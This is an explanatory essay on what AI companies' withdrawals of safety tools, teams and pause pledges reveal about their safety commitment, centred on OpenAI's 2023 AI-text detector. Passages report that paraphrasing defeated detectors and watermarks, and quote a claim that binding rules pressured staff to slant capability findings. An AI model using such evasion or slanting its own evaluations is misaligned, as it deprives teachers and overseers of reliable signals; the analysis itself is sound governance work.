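# What an AI company's withdrawal of a safety tool says about its commitment to safety

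## What companies withdraw, and three ways to read it

In July 2023 OpenAI shut down a free web tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. The tool had been public for less than six months. OpenAI explained in a short note at the top of the launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), that the tool was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy". A teacher or regulator who read the note could conclude that OpenAI was being candid about a product that did not work, that it had lost interest in detection and neglected the product, or that it wanted to remove an embarrassment from its website.

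People outside the company have a practical reason to care which reading is right, because much of AI safety still depends on what companies choose to do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the leading developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but both laws leave the content of the rules to the developers, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A regulator would therefore want to know whether dropping one safety measure is a sign that a company will drop others.

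A safety tool here is anything a company offers or maintains to reduce or reveal harm from AI, including software, a team of researchers or a written commitment. The definition is broad because the company can decide on its own to take any of these away, and the people who relied on it mostly learn the reason from the company. A company makes a withdrawal when it ends, shrinks or shelves a safety tool it had released, promised or built. This doesn't imply fault, since replacing a bad detector with a better one is also a withdrawal. An outsider is anyone who must judge the company without access to its internal records, such as a user, a journalist, a researcher or a regulator.

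### Four kinds of withdrawal

The plainest kind of withdrawal is when a company shuts down or cuts back a tool it has released. Examples are OpenAI's detector, Perspective (a service for scoring toxic comments that Google is closing in 2026), and the automated content detection that Meta cut back in 2025. All of these use classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as human-written and AI-written. The US standards agency, NIST, explains in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that most classifiers output a probability, and somebody then picks a threshold above which the answer counts as yes. In an AI-text detector, a higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more AI text.

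A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. OpenAI measured a rate of 9% for its 2023 detector. If student essays resemble OpenAI's test texts, the detector would wrongly flag nine of every hundred honest essays. This rate means little without the share of AI text that the detector catches, since a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero.

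A company can also finish a tool and not release it, so outsiders can't try it. OpenAI did this with a watermark for ChatGPT's text. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generating system places in the content itself, in the pixels or the choice of words, so that a matching detector can recognise it. Watermarks help establish provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it was made. A watermark detector checks for the planted pattern, whereas a classifier estimates a text's origin from how it reads. OpenAI eventually released a text watermark in October 2026, in response to EU law, and described it in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). With a false positive target of 1%, its detector catches about 80% of passages 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of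 words change*.

Outsiders may find it harder to tell whether a company has withdrawn a safety team. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI flatly denied it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts, which barely differ on the facts. In both, senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. The dispute is over whether that arrangement amounts to disbanding a team.

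The remaining kind of withdrawal is a dropped promise. The promises that matter most are in safety frameworks, which are a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve that have in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, removed the central promise of its framework, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges.

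### Three readings

The performance reading is that the company withdrew the tool because the tool did not work well enough. The priority reading is that the company withdrew it because the company now gives that safety work less money, staff or authority. The reputation reading is that the company withdrew the tool, or chose the wording and date of the withdrawal, to protect its image.

In its note about the detector, OpenAI gives only the performance reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* suggested a reputation reading: OpenAI had known the error rates from the start, so perhaps it released a weak detector on purpose, as "anti-marketing" against AI detectors in general. That is a guess, and the launch announcement contains a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI wanted feedback on whether imperfect detectors are useful. The priority reading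 tends to come up when people leave. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of Superalignment, quit OpenAI in 2024, Lawfare published the argument that the company's earlier boardroom fight no longer looked like ordinary corporate politics, because the two had left what was arguably the best place in the world for researchers with their worries.

A promise can work badly, just as software can. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, gave roughly this reason for the company's decision to drop its binding commitments. The old rules, in the words Gallagher quotes, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A rule that tempts people to slant their test results is defective. A critic can answer that a promise to pause is supposed to put pressure on a company when its systems may have those capabilities, so the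 pressure showed that the promise was working.

More than one reading, and even all three, can be true of a single withdrawal. The detector's accuracy was poor, so the performance reading is true, but it may not be the whole explanation. More people and more time can sometimes improve accuracy, and OpenAI may have decided that this tool did not deserve them. Once the company had given up on fixing it, it still had to choose when and how to announce the withdrawal, whether or not it had its image in mind. The three readings are compatible because they explain separate things, namely what was wrong with the tool, why nobody fixed it, and why the company announced its end as it did.

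A good way for an outsider to judge which reason mattered most is to ask whether the company would have kept a better tool. That question is awkward for OpenAI, which did not release its ChatGPT watermark even though internal documents rated it "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. OpenAI said anyone could defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text. The company also had a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it carried a watermark.

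### What "commitment" can mean

Whichever reading people accept, they tend to treat it as a verdict on the company's commitment to safety, but they mean different things by commitment. Some mean the money and staff devoted to safety. Others mean whether anyone responsible for safety has the authority to stop a release. Still others mean whether the company's leaders believe what they say about risk.

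A company can change how it oversees safety without cutting safety staff or budget. TNW noted that when OpenAI rearranged its Preparedness work, nobody appeared to lose a job, but no single team had the whole picture any longer. A few weeks earlier, Chen (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. Such a change could leave the safety budget the same, but one person now weighs research deadlines against safety objections, where previously two people could have argued about them.

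Someone at OpenAI still had the authority to stop a release after that summer. Later in the year the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It matters who makes that decision, because executives who stop one release on their own judgement can approve the next one the same way. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found that outsiders could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind was able to halt a release without the executives' consent.

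Sincerity is the hardest of these to assess and possibly the least useful. Gallagher argues that voluntary commitments break down under competition even when no one involved is negligent, because a company that slows down falls behind those that don't. A regulator who accepts this should worry less about whether executives meant a promise when they made it and more about what they would lose by keeping it.

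### What outsiders can and cannot see

The company's notice is usually the first piece of evidence, and where it appears is also informative. OpenAI made no new announcement about withdrawing its detector. According to Futurism (2023), it quietly updated the old blog post and removed the link to the tool from its website.

OpenAI's note is dated July 20, 2023, one day before the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, 2023, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The note also mentions a commitment to help users tell whether "audio or visual content is AI-generated", which is the wording of the White House pledge in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. So whoever wrote the note had the pledge in mind. That item of the pledge doesn't include text, so OpenAI was giving up a text tool just as it promised tools for sound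 and pictures. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI chose the date because of the pledge.

It takes longer to see whether a company replaces the tool it withdrew. In the 2023 note, OpenAI wrote that it was researching better provenance techniques for text. It introduced a text watermark more than three years later, to meet a legal requirement.

Former staff can also provide evidence, because they know things that outsiders don't, though they may also hold grudges. Leike, for example, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", TNW reported. Silence from current staff is weaker evidence than it looks, at least where a contract forbids them to criticise the company. The Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for actively enforcing such an agreement.

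Some outsiders monitor AI companies for changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly sends OpenAI and DeepSeek models material on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse. It detected unannounced changes in company policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public tracker of changes to AI companies' safety policies. Both methods need something public to check, either a system that answers queries or a document with earlier versions, so neither helps with a watermark that was never released.

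Outsiders can't see a company's budgets, its internal test results or the names of the people who made a decision. Gallagher relates that when the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for an upgraded version of its Gemini model in February 2026, a spokesperson eventually replied that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Outsiders can't check that claim without the test results. OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, but it has not told the public who made the decision. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps by sending companies a questionnaire, though this relies on what the companies report about themselves.

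Outsiders usually can't see the facts that would decide between these readings. Test results would confirm or refute the performance reading, and budget figures would do the same for the priority reading. To establish the reputation reading, an outsider would need to know who chose the withdrawal date and what they said to each other about it. The detector is a partial exception, because OpenAI had published its error rates at launch.

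### The seven cases

The four kinds of withdrawal described above include seven cases, counting OpenAI's team changes after Superalignment as one. The cases come from four companies, and each left enough of a public record to debate. They are not a random sample. Four of the seven concern OpenAI, but journalists report its changes more than any other company's, so the count is not evidence that OpenAI withdraws more than its rivals do. A company that draws less attention can let a tool lapse unreported.

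The choice also favours companies that never offered much, since they have little to withdraw that would make headlines. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, the maker of the Grok models.

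## How a withdrawal can count as evidence

A withdrawal is evidence about a company's commitment to safety only if companies with little commitment withdraw tools more often than other companies do. If a careful company and a careless one would both have dropped the same tool, the withdrawal shouldn't change anyone's opinion. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither explanation. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more an outsider should change their mind.

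### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's commitment to safety is low. Suppose also that companies with low commitment withdraw this sort of tool 30% of the time, and other companies withdraw it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5.

Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 400 have low commitment to safety and 600 don't. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second withdraw the tool, each group accounts for 120 withdrawals. Half of the companies that withdraw therefore have low commitment, so the outsider should raise the estimated probability of low commitment from 40% to 50%. That is a modest change, even though the withdrawal may have brought the company a week of bad headlines.

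The outsider then waits a year to see whether the company replaces the tool. Suppose that, among companies that withdrew such a tool, 80% of those with low commitment don't replace it in that time, compared with 30% of the rest.

| What the outsider has seen | Low-commitment companies | Other companies | Chance that commitment is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| A withdrawal | 120 | 120 | 50% |
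| A withdrawal and no replacement within a year | 96 | 36 | about 73% |
| A withdrawal and a replacement within a year | 24 | 84 | about 22% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the crowd. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the observation's likelihood ratio. The odds start at 40 to 60. Multiplying by 1.5 makes them even, and multiplying again by 80/30 makes them about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If the company does replace the tool, the second multiplier is 20/70 instead, and the chance falls to 22%.

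In this example the outsider learns much more from the company's later conduct than from the withdrawal. That will be true whenever the two kinds of company differ more in whether they replace a tool than in whether they withdraw it, which seems plausible for most software. Careful companies also shut down products that don't work, so the two kinds should withdraw tools at similar rates. A replacement takes staff and money, often after the press has stopped covering the withdrawal. The assumption is weaker where nobody knows how to build a better tool, because then even a careful company will have no replacement after a year.

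The ratio also depends on the tool. If outsiders had already found that a detector was often wrong, they should expect almost any company to drop it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the withdrawal is little evidence against the company's commitment to safety. The ratio is higher if the tool worked well, because a careful company had little reason to drop it.

People can agree on every ratio and still disagree about the company because they started with different probabilities. Someone who starts at 10% instead of 40% gets to only 14% after the withdrawal and 31% after a year without a replacement. The same evidence is also easy to count twice. Ten articles about one shutdown count as one observation, and so do a shutdown and a resignation that both resulted from the same budget meeting.

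### Cheap talk and costly signals

The company's explanation is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. A company whose detector was inaccurate will say so, but a company that had lost interest in detection could just as easily say the same thing. The explanation is therefore what economists call cheap talk, and it does little to distinguish the two companies.

Words alone can still inform people when both sides want the truth to be known. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the example of a coin toss that only one of two players can see. If both players win when the other guesses correctly, words are enough. They may not be enough if the player who saw the coin would gain from a wrong guess. A company that withdraws a safety tool is often in that position, because it would like outsiders to accept the most flattering explanation.

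Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how a signal can be believable even when some senders would like to mislead. Employers in the model can't tell able applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from less able ones, who are worth 1. Schooling makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, a worker who gets the schooling earns an extra 1. It would cost a less able worker 1.5, so only able workers, who spend 0.75, enrol. Employers can then trust the diploma as a sign of ability. This works only if they require between 1 and 2 units, because everyone would enrol if they required less and nobody would if they required more.

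So how hard a signal is to send matters less than how much harder it is for a dishonest sender than for an honest one. Technology can remove that difference. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which builds on Spence's idea, warns that generative AI makes it much easier for job applicants and entrepreneurs to produce the signals that employers and investors rely on.

A costly signal is an act that is believable because a company without the claimed intention would lose too much by doing it. For example, a company could let independent auditors test a tool that it is about to withdraw and publish whatever they find. The findings would do the company little harm if the tool really is inaccurate, but they would embarrass it if the tool works and the company just doesn't want to pay for it any more. A large donation to safety research costs the company the same amount whatever its reason for the withdrawal,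 so it is less informative than its price suggests.

People don't always make this distinction. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken the sender more effort to make. The senders of the laborious promises were not significantly more trustworthy than the others. When Bradley asked the recipients directly, they didn't believe that the laborious promises were more reliable, though they had acted as if they were.

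### *Decoding Intentions* and the dispute over it

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It was written mainly for policymakers and is mostly about governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models.

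The CSET report distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise, such as a promise to test its models, and breaking that promise would hurt its reputation. Sunk costs come up front, such as the cost of building a large testing facility. Installment costs fall due later, as when a company commits to keep verifying its systems. Reducible costs also come up front, but the company can recover them through what it does afterwards, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

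In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds to ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They are sceptical of sunk and installment costs, because a state bears these however it behaves later. A state with bad intentions has even more to gain from being trusted than a harmless one, so it will accept the cost, wait, and then do as it likes. A company has less to gain, but the same reasoning applies to one that wants to look safe while lawmakers decide how strictly to regulate it. Such a company might fund a safety team for years and disband it once the law has passed.

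Tying hands avoids this problem only if breaking the promise would hurt the company. When a company drops a public promise and loses no customers, staff or political support, outsiders learn that the promise did little to bind it. A free public safety service looks more like an installment cost, except that the company can stop paying for it. Outsiders can give the company credit for the years it ran the service, but they had no guarantee that it would continue.

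Patell and Guest also point out that the usual models assume a sender's intentions stay fixed. But leaders leave, and those who stay change their minds. A company may therefore make a promise sincerely and no longer mean it three years later, so breaking the promise doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made it.

The passage of *Decoding Intentions* that caused trouble compared OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it also published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The CSET paper judged that the card had largely failed as a signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper viewed Anthropic more favorably, because it had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. In a passage quoted in The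 Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper said Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

One of those authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email seen by the New York Times and quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

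The following May, Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman reportedly accepted that his approach had been "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. His complaint does fit the theory in one respect. A company's own director has more to lose by criticizing it than a competitor does, so the same criticism is more believable from the director.

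None of this settled whether the comparison was fair. A company whose chatbot isn't ready will also delay its release, and outsiders couldn't see how ready Claude was or how much revenue the delay cost. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company, so the delay may have won it some goodwill with recruits and regulators. The delay is still better evidence than a statement of principles, since Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. But it is evidence about Anthropic at that time, and the company has since dropped its promise to pause.

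Toner has since read OpenAI's conduct more favourably. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when the company slowed work on a model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, she called the pause a positive sign. A pause sets a company back in a competitive market. The same article lists four people with current or past responsibility for safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, which an outsider would probably count as a negative sign. CSET had warned that a company can send several signals at once, and that these may contradict each other. Its one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may weigh what they give up differently from governments.

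### How easily a company can fake a signal

Rosenstock prefers to ask how hard a signal is to fake. A gazelle that spots a predator sometimes leaps high into the air, and since a slow or sick gazelle can't do this, the leap is good evidence that the animal would be hard to catch. Poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators, but harmless frogs can have them too, so the colours are weaker evidence. Most signals fall somewhere between these two. When a company withdraws a safety tool, a replacement that outsiders can test for themselves is almost as hard to fake as the gazelle's leap, while an announcement that the company is "exploring better approaches" is much easier to fake.

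A signal that could be faked can still be evidence if sending it requires a sacrifice. Rosenstock describes a model, built with a colleague, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can apologise after they cheat. Apologies can sustain cooperation if they either require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, and if the same players meet often enough for an apology to matter. A withdrawal notice resembles an apology, since the company admits that a tool fell short and often promises to do better. By this reasoning, a notice should count for little unless the company gives something up by issuing it, or outsiders will be able to hold the promise against the company later.

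Rosenstock also thinks outsiders spend too much effort on intentions, which nobody can detect. The employees who write a company's ethical principles may believe them, and the principles can still be useless for predicting what the company will do. A company can also mislead people with true statements, for instance by publishing a measure on which its product does well and omitting one on which it does badly. An outsider who reads that a detector had "low accuracy" should therefore ask which measure of accuracy the company used and whether its other products do better on it.

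The meaning of a signal also depends on its context. Rosenstock gives the example of student essays, which teachers used to take as evidence that students had learned something. ChatGPT broke that connection, although the essays looked the same. Shutting down a weak detector likewise reflects worse on a company if a competitor has solved the problem than if rivals' detectors are just as weak.

### What investors make of a recall

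Product recalls give some idea of how an audience interprets a withdrawal, because investors react within a day or two. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive recalls of consumer products in the United States, in which the company acted before the safety regulator required a recall, with passive ones. The sample covered 1996 to 2007 and contained 24 proactive and 65 passive recalls, according to a table of earlier research in Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013), *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*.

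The researchers looked at abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. On the day of the announcement, these averaged −0.6% for the proactive companies and +0.38% for the passive ones, though the second figure was not statistically different from zero. Investors appeared to punish prompt recalls more than slow ones. Chen, Ganesan and Liu argued that investors took a prompt recall as a sign that the company expected large losses.

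Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in China. They studied 42 recalls between 2002 and March 2011, and share prices fell more after the 23 passive recalls than after the 19 proactive ones. They suggest that Chinese investors saw a prompt recall as responsible behaviour and a forced one as a sign of a serious defect. The study is weak evidence that the meaning of a recall depends on context, partly because the difference was significant only at the 10% level. In addition, all 19 proactive recalls came from the car industry, compared with one of the passive recalls, so the comparison is almost the same as one between cars and everything else. Share prices fell especially far after food recalls, which included milk powder tainted with melamine.

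The American result is more awkward for anyone who hopes that markets reward candour, but it doesn't show that the companies that recalled promptly were less careful. A prompt recall can be bad news for shareholders, who want to know what the defect will cost the company, and good news for a regulator, who wants to know how the company will handle the next one.

### Companies with nothing to withdraw

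Some managers will avoid making a prompt recall if it hurts. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) describe managers who suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. An AI company in the same position might leave a bad detector online, where it would keep flagging honest students' work as AI-written.

Another, easier way to avoid a withdrawal is never to release the tool. If outsiders count every withdrawal against a company, then every release carries an expected penalty, equal to the chance that the tool will fail multiplied by the penalty for withdrawing it. This expected penalty is highest for experimental tools because they are the most likely to fail. A tool with a 50% chance of failing carries five times the expected penalty of one with a 10% chance.

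This selection problem can also mislead an outsider who doesn't want to punish anyone. Suppose that, in the invented example of 1,000 companies, a quarter of the 400 low-commitment companies release a safety tool and half of the 600 others do. Then 100 low-commitment companies and 300 others have a tool to withdraw. At the same withdrawal rates as before, 30 and 60 of them withdraw it, so a company that withdraws a tool has a 33% chance of low commitment. Of the 600 companies that never released a tool, 300 have low commitment, or 50%. The companies that get bad headlines for withdrawing a tool are therefore less likely to have low commitment than those that never released one.

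Those numbers depend on careful companies being more likely to release safety tools in the first place. If careless companies release them just as readily, perhaps for the publicity, the advantage disappears. Outsiders could cause this by rewarding releases. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If regulators gave credit for every safety tool on a company's website, companies would put up tools that nobody maintains and leave them up.

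Outsiders can avoid most of this by judging the explanation and the follow-up instead of the withdrawal. A company that publishes its test results, explains what went wrong and releases something better then loses little by having tried, while a company that drops a tool without explanation still faces a penalty. That penalty would fall heavily on a company that had planned to neglect its tool, as it should.

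A company's explanation for a withdrawal counts as evidence only if somebody can check it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes that neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without publishing all the evidence behind them. He also wants rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. Either would help outsiders check the reason a company gives for a withdrawal.

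Judging a company by what it does after a withdrawal takes time, and a regulator may have to decide before the year is up. The company can also release a token replacement, so outsiders would need to test the new tool before giving credit for it. A replacement required by law deserves less credit than a voluntary one, because careless companies have to obey the law too. OpenAI's release of a text watermark in response to European rules is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than the same release would have been in 2023.

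## OpenAI's detector for AI-written text, 2023

OpenAI released its detector on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, when teachers were asking how to tell its writing from their students'. Kelly reports in *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to ‘low rate of accuracy’* that public schools in New York City and Seattle had already banned ChatGPT from their networks and devices. The detector was free and stayed online until July 20.

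### How the detector worked

OpenAI made the detector by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The training examples came in pairs, one text by a person and one by an AI on the same topic. To make a pair, OpenAI split a human text into a prompt and a response, then had an AI model write its own response to the prompt. It used models from several developers because it wanted to detect text from other companies' models too. Matching the topics prevented the detector from telling the texts apart by subject. If the human texts had been about cookery and the AI texts about law, it could have got nearly every example right by learning to recognise recipes.

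Users pasted a text into a web page and got one of five verdicts, ranging from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI set the threshold for "likely" high to keep the false positive rate low. It didn't show users the probability behind a verdict or plan to release the model. OpenAI conceded that anyone could still use the web page to practise evading detection by rewording a text until the verdict changed.

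OpenAI also disclosed the detector's other limits. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters (about two paragraphs) and did much worse in languages other than English. On text unlike its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer. OpenAI also doubted that detection would have an advantage over evasion in the long term.

### What the error rates mean for a school

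In OpenAI's own test on a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. At those rates, the detector would flag 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the 800 human-written ones. A teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong about 58% of them.

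A flag is some evidence that an essay is AI-written. Its likelihood ratio of 26 to 9, or about 2.9, raises the chance from 20% to 42%. The absence of a flag means almost nothing, since the detector misses 148 AI essays and an unflagged essay still has a 17% chance of being AI-written. Flags would be more reliable if AI essays were more common. If AI had written half of the essays, only about a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

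Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The detector classifies 780 of the 1,000 essays correctly, or 78%, but simply labeling every essay human-written would achieve 80%.

These numbers strongly support the performance reading, and they make the bare fact of the shutdown weak evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety.

### What outside testers found

Some outside tests found the detector more accurate. For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected answers from students and from ChatGPT to the same questions at New York University Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 5% of the student answers and missed 49% of ChatGPT's. At those rates, the school with 1,000 essays would get 102 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 28% of the flags would be wrong, compared with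 58% at OpenAI's reported rates. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ibrahim and colleagues also counted the milder verdict "possibly AI-generated" as a flag, and OpenAI's phrase "challenge set" suggests that the company chose difficult texts for its own test.

The detector did very badly once somebody tried to fool it. Ibrahim and colleagues put ChatGPT's answers through Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool popular with students, and tried each of its modes to see whether any version would pass. OpenAI's detector then missed 98% of the answers, and GPTZero, a rival, missed 95%.

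In spring 2023, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 detectors on 54 documents for *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* and concluded that such tools were "neither accurate nor reliable". OpenAI's detector flagged none of the 18 human-written documents, but it confidently recognised only 9 of 18 unedited ChatGPT texts. It got 54% of all the documents right, tying with GPTZero for eighth place.

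OpenAI's 2023 detector did worse than the company's own older one, which was built to recognise text from GPT-2 and came third with 72% accuracy. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, came first. It got 76% of the documents right, and recognised 17 of the 18 unedited ChatGPT texts without flagging any human-written ones. Turnitin knew that the researchers were testing its product, and 54 documents is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that a better detector was possible in 2023, and that OpenAI's poor accuracy was partly a matter of how much effort the company chose to put in.

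That somewhat supports the priority reading. But Turnitin sells detection, and its detector caught only 2 of 9 texts after paraphrasing. OpenAI had also hired a researcher in 2022 to work on watermarking text, so it may have thought that method deserved the effort instead.

### Why July?

OpenAI knew in January that its detector missed about three-quarters of AI text. Low accuracy can explain why OpenAI withdrew the tool, but it can't by itself explain why OpenAI released it at all, or why it withdrew it in July rather than sooner.

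OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, a case study it wrote for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on AI-generated media. OpenAI said it had released the detector because teachers and others wanted clarity about detection, and rival tools were circulating without a clear statement of their limits. It wanted to offer an imperfect tool that would "contextualize the limitations of this approach". This explanation is fairly close to The Decoder's guess about "anti-marketing", without the cynicism. OpenAI said it took the tool down because of feedback about its accuracy and because people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite the warnings.

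OpenAI had clearly warned against using the detector as a primary decision-making tool. Kelly reported that Lama Ahmad, who co-wrote the launch announcement, told CNN that teachers should be "really careful" with it in cases of suspected cheating. But the announcement also said that good classifiers could help with academic dishonesty, and worried teachers may well have remembered that better than the warnings.

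Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many teachers used the detector, but demand for such tools was high. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported that universities had used Turnitin's detector to check 65 million essays in three months. Weber-Wulff and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool stopped working in the late afternoon and early evening in Europe, presumably because American users had overloaded it.

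The July withdrawal would also fit a concern about misuse of the detector in classrooms. American schools were on holiday, and teachers were preparing for their first full school year with ChatGPT. A company worried about false accusations would want the tool gone before classes resumed. But OpenAI has never cited the school calendar, and it hasn't published the feedback it received, so outsiders have to take even the fuller account largely on trust.

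Newer models are another possible cause. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, six weeks after the detector. If the detector did worse on GPT-4's writing, its accuracy really would have fallen between January and July. OpenAI has published no test of this, and later research shows that either result was possible. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from three companies rewrite scientific abstracts, then tested whether detectors trained on each company's earlier models could recognise rewrites by its next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

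Retraining on the new model's text nearly always fixed the problem in that study. So if GPT-4 did break OpenAI's detector, the company could probably have repaired it, at least for a while, but would have had to repair it again for later models. Choosing not to maintain the detector would be a decision about priorities, even if the announcement mentioned only accuracy.

### The White House commitments

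*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies, which the White House announced the day after the shutdown. In the fifth, the companies agree to develop provenance systems, watermarks or both for the "audio or visual content" their systems create. They also promise tools that let people check whether a company's own system made a particular piece of content.

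The commitment covers only models more powerful than those already released at the time, which included GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It exempts content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It also leaves out text, which some of the press missed. DW's *AI* reported that the watermarks would cover text, in the same article that quoted an official saying the plan "applies to audio and visual content".

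OpenAI therefore broke no promise by removing its text detector, and the new commitment didn't require it to do so. The removal and the commitment could still be connected. Staff preparing a pledge about detection tools would have had reason to look at the one OpenAI already offered, and executives may not have wanted to promise reliable tools while the company's website offered an unreliable one. The timing is consistent with OpenAI protecting its reputation in this way, but equally consistent with a summer clean-up before the school year. Nobody has produced an email or a witness connecting the shutdown with the pledge. Misuse of the tool is the best-supported of the possible triggers, because OpenAI later gave that reason.

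### What the notice left out

The notice is two sentences at the top of the January announcement. The first says the tool was unavailable as of July 20, but OpenAI may have written the notice on a different day. It had posted the notice by July 24, when Voicebot covered it in *AI Correction* (2023). The second sentence mentions a commitment on audio and visual content that the White House didn't announce until July 21, so OpenAI either referred to the commitment a day early or added the notice after withdrawing the tool.

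OpenAI included no new test results in the notice. To find out what "low rate of accuracy" meant, readers had to rely on the January figures further down the page, which didn't show whether the detector had got worse since then. OpenAI also set no date or target for its research on text provenance, so nobody could show that it had missed one. The review *AI for scientific integrity* found in 2025 that the company had released no new version of the classifier.

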